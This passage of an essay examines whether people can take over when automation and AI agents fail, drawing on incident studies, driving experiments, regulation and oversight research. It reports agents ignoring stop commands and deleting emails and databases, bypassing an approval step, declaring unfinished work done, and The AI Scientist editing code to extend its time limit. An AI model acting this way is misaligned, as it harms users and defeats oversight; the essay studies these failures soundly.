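| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person does not restore control | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | People can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent gradually departs from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
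| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once managed themselves | 54 | 5 |

None of the 12 types involves an agent that stops working. In many of the worst cases, people instead could not stop the agent. An agent built with OpenClaw started deleting a Meta director's emails in bulk and kept going after she sent stop commands from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. Another agent, running in the coding tool Cursor, deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

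Wang and colleagues conclude that users need controls between handing over the whole task and switching the agent off. People who regained control often had to use something other than the interface through which they gave instructions. When an Alexa speaker played loud music at 2 a.m. in an empty flat in Germany, the owner could not stop it from his phone, and police had to enter and unplug it. Restrictions typed into a prompt were also unreliable. A coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database even though its user had told it to change nothing.

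The examples are good evidence that such controls were missing where things went wrong. They don't show how often controls are missing, because incidents that users prevent by pausing an agent in time are not reported as disasters. Some agents, such as CowPilot, do offer intermediate controls.

The absence of stops from the databases is an even weaker guide to how often they happen, because the databases collect cases that caused harm or public controversy, and an agent that quits halfway through a task usually just annoys its user. The search also missed some relevant cases in the two databases. When the researchers checked 280 of the records they had passed over, 23 qualified. At that rate, they missed about 230 in total, roughly a quarter of all the relevant incidents. However, none of the 23 needed a new category.

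The record also depends on whose version of events reached the press. Wang and colleagues write that in the Amazon outage linked to Kiro, the agent inherited an engineer's permissions, bypassed a required second approval and took a service offline for about 13 hours. Amazon disputed parts of the press account. Someone sorting news stories usually has no equivalent of the flight recorder that air accident investigators can use to check people's claims.

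### Agents that stop before the work is done

Users' complaints include more cases of automated partners stopping than the incident databases do. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 in which users described an agent carrying out a task in a way they had not wanted or expected. These posts contained 6,623 separate complaints, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories.

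One category, premature termination, accounted for 301 complaints (4.5%). These are true stops, in which the agent gives up, puts off the rest of the work or declares the task finished when it is not. A larger category, with 1,017 complaints (15.4%), covers agents that keep running without making meaningful progress. An agent that hangs without producing anything has also stopped contributing, even though the screen shows it as working, but one that keeps changing files in a loop is closer to an agent that produces wrong output. The researchers excluded outages and crashes, so their count leaves out the most obvious stops.

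An automated partner can fail silently even if it sends a message when it stops. In one of the scenarios that Mittal and colleagues based on real posts, an agent works for a couple of hours on turning a website into a mobile app, then says it has finished. The user finds that some screens are not connected and that parts of the app still rely on the old website. The agent's message gave the user no reason to look for these problems, and the user has to work out what is missing before taking over.

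In another scenario, an agent asked to add four languages to an app spends half an hour "thinking" without changing a file. The user could start from the original files, since there is no half-finished work to understand. But the agent has used up the day's allowance, so the user can't simply ask it to try again. A language model wrote each of the two scenarios from several posts, so they illustrate typical complaints rather than particular events.

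A third kind of half-finished work arises when the person stops the agent. When the Meta director ended the program, it had not finished tidying her inbox, and she could not restore the emails it had deleted. By comparison, the pilots of Flight 447 had very little to repair when they took over from the autopilot.

### What users noticed and said they did

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who used agents frequently, nearly half of them software engineers. Each participant read about five of the 23 kinds of failure and rated how serious and how noticeable each one was, from 1 to 5. People who had experienced a failure rated their own experience, and the others imagined it.

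People rated premature termination as one of the less serious failures, with an average score of 2.35, compared with 4.24 for bypassing security controls and 4.14 for exposing private information. Eleven of the 17 people who rated agents running without progress had experienced it. Across the 23 categories, people tended to expect the more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61).

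People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible, and they were more willing to delegate similar work again. Mittal and colleagues relate this to people's known tendency to give more weight to risks they read about than to risks they have lived through. Some of the difference in noticeability could have a simpler explanation, since people can only report experiencing failures they noticed. The ratings may therefore make hidden failures look easier to catch than they are.

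Memory was a poor guide to how common the failures were. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific case of an agent doing a task in a way they had not wanted. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. The number of complaints on Reddit also did not match the survey's estimates of how common each failure was.

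When asked what they did about a failure, some participants described a takeover. One found that an agent had changed more than it should have, so they inspected the changes, discarded them all and redid the original fix by hand. Another stopped an agent that was expanding a task, left its work unused and gave it new directions. Both rated the failure near the bottom of the seriousness scale and were willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues do not report how many people did the work themselves and how many prompted the agent again, although that comparison would be the most informative about takeovers.

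People who had experienced an agent failure most often said their longer-term response was to give the agent different instructions, which made up 36% of the measures they described. After an agent had misreported its work, people tended to say they would check its output by hand. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting what the agent was allowed to do.

These answers are weak evidence of what people do when an agent fails. Of the 365 answers, 178 came from people who had not experienced the failure in question, and the rest relied on memories that had already proved patchy. People also know that saying they check carefully makes them look good, and the SonarSource survey suggested that even developers who distrust AI-generated code do not always check it.

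Many agents log their actions, so researchers could measure how long a stopped agent sat idle before its user did anything, and whether the user then finished the work or restarted the agent. Neither Mittal and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues had such logs.

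## Keeping people able to take over, or designing so that they need not

The co-pilot who lost control of Air France 447 had practised for unreliable airspeed, but not in conditions like those he met. One lesson is that airlines should train pilots more realistically. Another is that an aircraft's safety should not depend on how well a startled pilot performs in the first minute. Designers of cars, control rooms and AI agents face the same choice of fallback, which can be a person, a second system or an automatic halt that keeps the task safe or running after the automation stops.

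### The case for each kind of fallback

People who favour a human fallback point to failures that nobody foresaw. Engineers can automate a response only to situations they have considered, and an automatic halt can itself fail or be wrong for the circumstances. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI agents. An agent turns a user's goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. Better agents will still fail, though less often, and someone will then have to work out what happened. People can sometimes do this without a script, as the 13 crews who kept control after losing their airspeed readings apparently did. On this view, people must know what the system is doing, stay in practice and have the authority to step in.

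The opposing view is that a person who rarely has to act makes a poor backup, and a worse one as the automation improves. The test-track crashes suggest that people told to stay ready may still be unable to do so. The instruction also makes them easy to blame. Passi and Singh use the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for failures that others helped cause. An automatic fallback avoids the problems of boredom and forgotten training, so engineers should use one instead of relying on a person if they can build one that works.

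A fallback is less useful if the same cause can disable both it and the main system. Suppose a second system works in 99% of cases where the first fails for an unrelated reason, but one in ten of the first system's failures has a cause that disables both. The second system then takes over successfully in about 89% of failures (0.9 × 0.99), and making it more reliable can't raise that above 90% while the shared cause remains. On Flight 447, another speed probe of the same design would probably have iced up too. The same cause can also affect people, as when the false readings that disrupted the flight's computers confused its crew.

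### What it costs to keep people ready

Researchers have tested warnings in more experiments than any other remedy. In driving studies that compared takeovers with and without a takeover request, drivers took over a little more than half a second faster with one. An earlier warning gives people more time, but the system has to issue it on weaker evidence, so more warnings will interrupt people needlessly. The system also can't warn people about a failure it can't detect.

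A lower degree of automation can also speed up recovery, by about 12 seconds in the Australian air traffic experiment, but performance is worse while the automation works. The meta-analysis of such experiments suggests that removing automation brings a fairly certain daily loss and a less certain gain on the rare occasions when automation fails. That may be worthwhile in a cockpit, but not where failures do little harm.

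Regular manual practice is a popular remedy, but there is less direct evidence for it. Airline pilots would have to practice navigating without the computer as well as flying by hand. Practicing on real flights might make the flying slightly less precise, and practicing in a simulator takes pilots away from paying work.

People take over faster once they have experienced failures. Drivers, for example, are about a second faster on their second takeover. But a second takeover in the same experiment usually resembles the first, so instructors would have to vary the failures and introduce them without warning. The main drawback is the time this training takes.

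In the Turkish school trial, hints avoided the loss of skill that came with an ordinary chatbot, but did not add any skill. They did not visibly lower practice scores, though teachers had to prepare material for them. A programmer with a deadline would also lose time, because working from a hint is usually slower than accepting finished code.

### Who should back up whom

Another remedy is to pass control back and forth, so that people keep doing some of the work. In adaptive automation, a computer decides when to switch, for example by tracking the person's eyes. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter tested two opposite ways of doing this in *Adaptive automation* (2018). Thirty-one people steered a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h on an empty road and had to change a CD six times during each drive, which lasted about six minutes.

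In the manual condition, drivers steered throughout. In the backup condition, they steered until they had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds, when automation took over. In the forced condition, the automation steered until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds, then handed steering back to them. Cabrall and colleagues found that carmakers commonly did something similar to the forced condition in 2017 models, to discourage drivers from relying too much on the automation.

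| Median result | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time under automation (average) | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from the lane centre, whole drive | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Average distance while steering by hand | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from the lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Reported workload | 46.7% | 31.7% | 46.7% |
| People who preferred it (number) | 8 | 22 | 1 |

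Forced switching had the best average over the whole drive because the automation did most of the steering. But the average does not show the moments when a driver with a CD in one hand suddenly had to steer. A car 3.14 metres off centre is mostly outside the five-metre-wide lane. Forced switching also did not deter people from looking away, which they did slightly more than when they drove manually.

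In the backup condition, the person did 78% of the steering and the automation took over when the person's steering lapsed, the reverse of the usual roles. This arrangement keeps the person in practice. Participants also steered better by hand than in the manual condition, perhaps because the automation had put the car back in the middle of the lane before handing back control.

They also looked away more when they had a backup. This did no harm because the automation never failed during the experiment, but if it had failed silently, they would have been looking at the CD player. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the danger of forced switching. The steering wheel was disconnected while the automation steered, so at each handover the car's steering jumped to match the wheel's angle.

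### Calculating when control should change hands

Cabrall and colleagues set their switching times by trial and error. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) instead calculate when a switch is worthwhile. Their model compares the expected future cost of leaving the automation in control, *A*, with that of human control, *H*. These costs can include steering errors and energy use. The model also counts the person's effort in switching, *h*, and adds a further cost, *a*, when the automation agrees to the handover.

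The person may also try to take control when the automation has not offered it. In a companion paper, Banik and Hovakimyan's *Flip-Team* (2026), *p* is the chance that such an override succeeds. In the first paper it is the likelihood that the person exercises the power to override at all. The expected costs are:

- leave the automation in control: *A*
- attempt an override: *pH* + (1 − *p*)*A* + *h*
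- agree on a handover: *H* + *h* + *a*

Suppose a delivery robot has started to stray. If it is left alone, it will cost its owner £100 on average. With a remote operator in control, the average would fall to £60. Switching costs the operator £12 worth of effort, and an agreed handover costs another £8.

| Choice | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the automation in control | £100 | £100 | £100 |
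| Attempt an override | £104 | £88 | £76 |
| Agree on a handover | £80 | £80 | £80 |

An override attempt is better than doing nothing if *p* exceeds 12/40, or 0.3. It is better than an agreed handover only if *p* exceeds 0.8. A robot that has silently stopped can't agree to a handover, which rules out the last row. With *p* at 0.2, the cheapest remaining choice is to do nothing and accept the £100 cost.

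The same arithmetic can be used to compare the two kinds of fallback. Warnings raise *p* and practice lowers *H*, while a safe halt lowers *A*. If the robot could pull over and wait at an expected cost of £70, that would be cheaper than calling even the most attentive operator in the table, which would then cost £73. If pulling over cost £90, calling the operator would be worthwhile again.

Comparing all three costs directly, as in the table, is safest because the general rule in both papers skips one comparison. If leaving the robot alone cost £78 and *p* were 0.2, following the rule would mean choosing the handover, which costs £80. This mistake can arise only when *p* is below *h*/(*h* + *a*), which is 0.6 here.

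In a simulation of a drone descending to a set height, the calculated policy had a total cost (lower is better) of 40.5, which was 6% below constant human control (43.2) and 11% below constant automation (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which contradicts its own results. A simpler policy, which gave the person control whenever the drone was far from its target, had a total cost of 55.3, so calling in a person merely because things are going badly can be worse than leaving either partner in charge throughout.

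However, the "human" in the simulation was a control program with an assumed level of attention. The whole descent lasted three seconds, while real drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds just to begin a takeover. The model also leaves out the main reason to doubt a human fallback, which is how long the person has been idle, so its penalty for human control is the same after a minute of monitoring as after a year.

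The value of *p* would be hard to obtain. Banik and Hovakimyan propose counting how often a person overrides the automation, as a share of the occasions when they could. Nothing is wrong on most of those occasions, so a low share may only mean that the automation works well. The method also can't give a value for a failure that has never happened, because there are no occasions to count.

### Automatic stops, and when stopping is dangerous

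Cars already combine the two kinds of fallback. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The maximum speed for these systems was 60 km/h when the original rules took effect in January 2021, and rose to 130 km/h on 4 January 2023.

When the system approaches a situation it can't handle, such as roadworks, bad weather or the motorway exit, it must issue a "transition demand" asking the driver to take over. It must also blank any built-in screen the driver is using for something else. If the driver doesn't resume control, the car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic procedure that may leave it on the hard shoulder, in the slowest lane or in its own lane. The same procedure applies after a severe failure of the system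 or the vehicle.

This helps when a driver doesn't respond, but it helps less when a driver responds immediately and steers badly, much as the co-pilot of Flight 447 did.

An automatic stop also needs working equipment. A car slowing from 130 km/h at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes 18 seconds to stop and travels about 325 metres. It has to steer, brake and watch for traffic all the way. Automation that has failed completely can't do this, so a dependable safe stop requires sensors, computers and power that survive the original failure.

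Even a successful stop can leave a car in a motorway lane. A May 2026 drafting proposal for new rules on automated driving, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new phrase is more accurate because stopping reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Some tasks cannot be stopped safely. An aircraft has to keep flying, so the closest it can come to stopping is to hold its attitude and power steady until someone understands the fault. Some chemical processes need constant control, and a patient may depend on the drug that an infusion pump delivers. Software can usually wait, but an agent that stops while moving records between two databases may leave both incomplete. Its designers can reduce this risk by letting it stop only between steps, or by making each step reversible.

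The system must also have no control over the halt that is meant to stop it. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past their time limit, the agent tried to extend the limit by editing the code.

### What the rules require

Regulators have gone further for vehicles without a driver. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, submit their safety management to audits and monitor the vehicles in use. European Union rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, exempt fully automated vehicles, which need nobody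 to take over, from having to monitor whether a driver is available.

The EU's AI Act relies much more on people. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and migration. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

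Article 14 mainly addresses machines that keep running when they should not. A person who can detect malfunctions may notice that a system has stopped, but the article does not require anyone to be able to take over the system's work. It also does not set a time for responding or provide for an overseer who fails to respond, as Regulation 157 does for drivers. These omissions matter little in recruitment, because job applications can wait, but they would matter more in a task that can't pause.

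The article also requires that systems be provided to users in a way that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since the drivers who crashed on the test track also knew their system's limits. Awareness is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that standards for checking compliance with Article 14 were still in development.

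None of these duties applies yet. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the original date as 2 August 2026, but an amending law signed in July 2026 postponed it. According to the text on EUR-Lex, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The article's wording did not change. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Cars and aircraft are mostly covered by their own sectors' laws, to which corresponding requirements are due to be added later.

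### Overseeing an agent in practice

Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in charge of an AI agent achieves little unless that person knows what the agent can do, can observe what it is doing and can control it, because they can't intervene in time without all three. In the agents they examined, builders had put most of their effort into intervention, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work, even though people need that account to know when to intervene.

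They cite Magentic-One, a team of five agents. Researchers asked it which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If the agents had stopped just before answering, the user might have found it quicker to start again than to read the record and continue.

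A half-finished job can also contain hidden mistakes. In a computational biology lab where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and combining them. Its answer happened to fall within the accepted range, and the researchers discovered the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Passi and Singh point out that when an agent completes 80% of a task, the user has to find out whether the rest is routine work or a sign of a deeper problem.

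They recommend that builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Builders should also provide clear controls for limiting an agent before it starts, and show each user only the information they need. Before adopting agents, organisations should secure access to logs and independent reviews. They should also decide who may halt an agent, withdraw its credentials or order a rerun, and give those people the time and training to do it. Teams and organisations need their own review procedures so that oversight does not depend on one user.

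All this slows the work down. Passi and Singh accept the delay in return for oversight, but recognise that an agent loses much of its value if someone has to review every action. The laboratory faced a similar trade-off when writing instructions for its agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, but detailed ones made it more expensive to run.

The recommendations are plausible, but Passi and Singh based them on fieldwork, interviews and earlier research, and did not test whether following them improves oversight. They also deal mainly with agents that do the wrong thing. Better records and clear authority would also help when an agent stops working, but Passi and Singh do not recommend that organisations keep enough people who can do the work without the agent, which a long outage would require.
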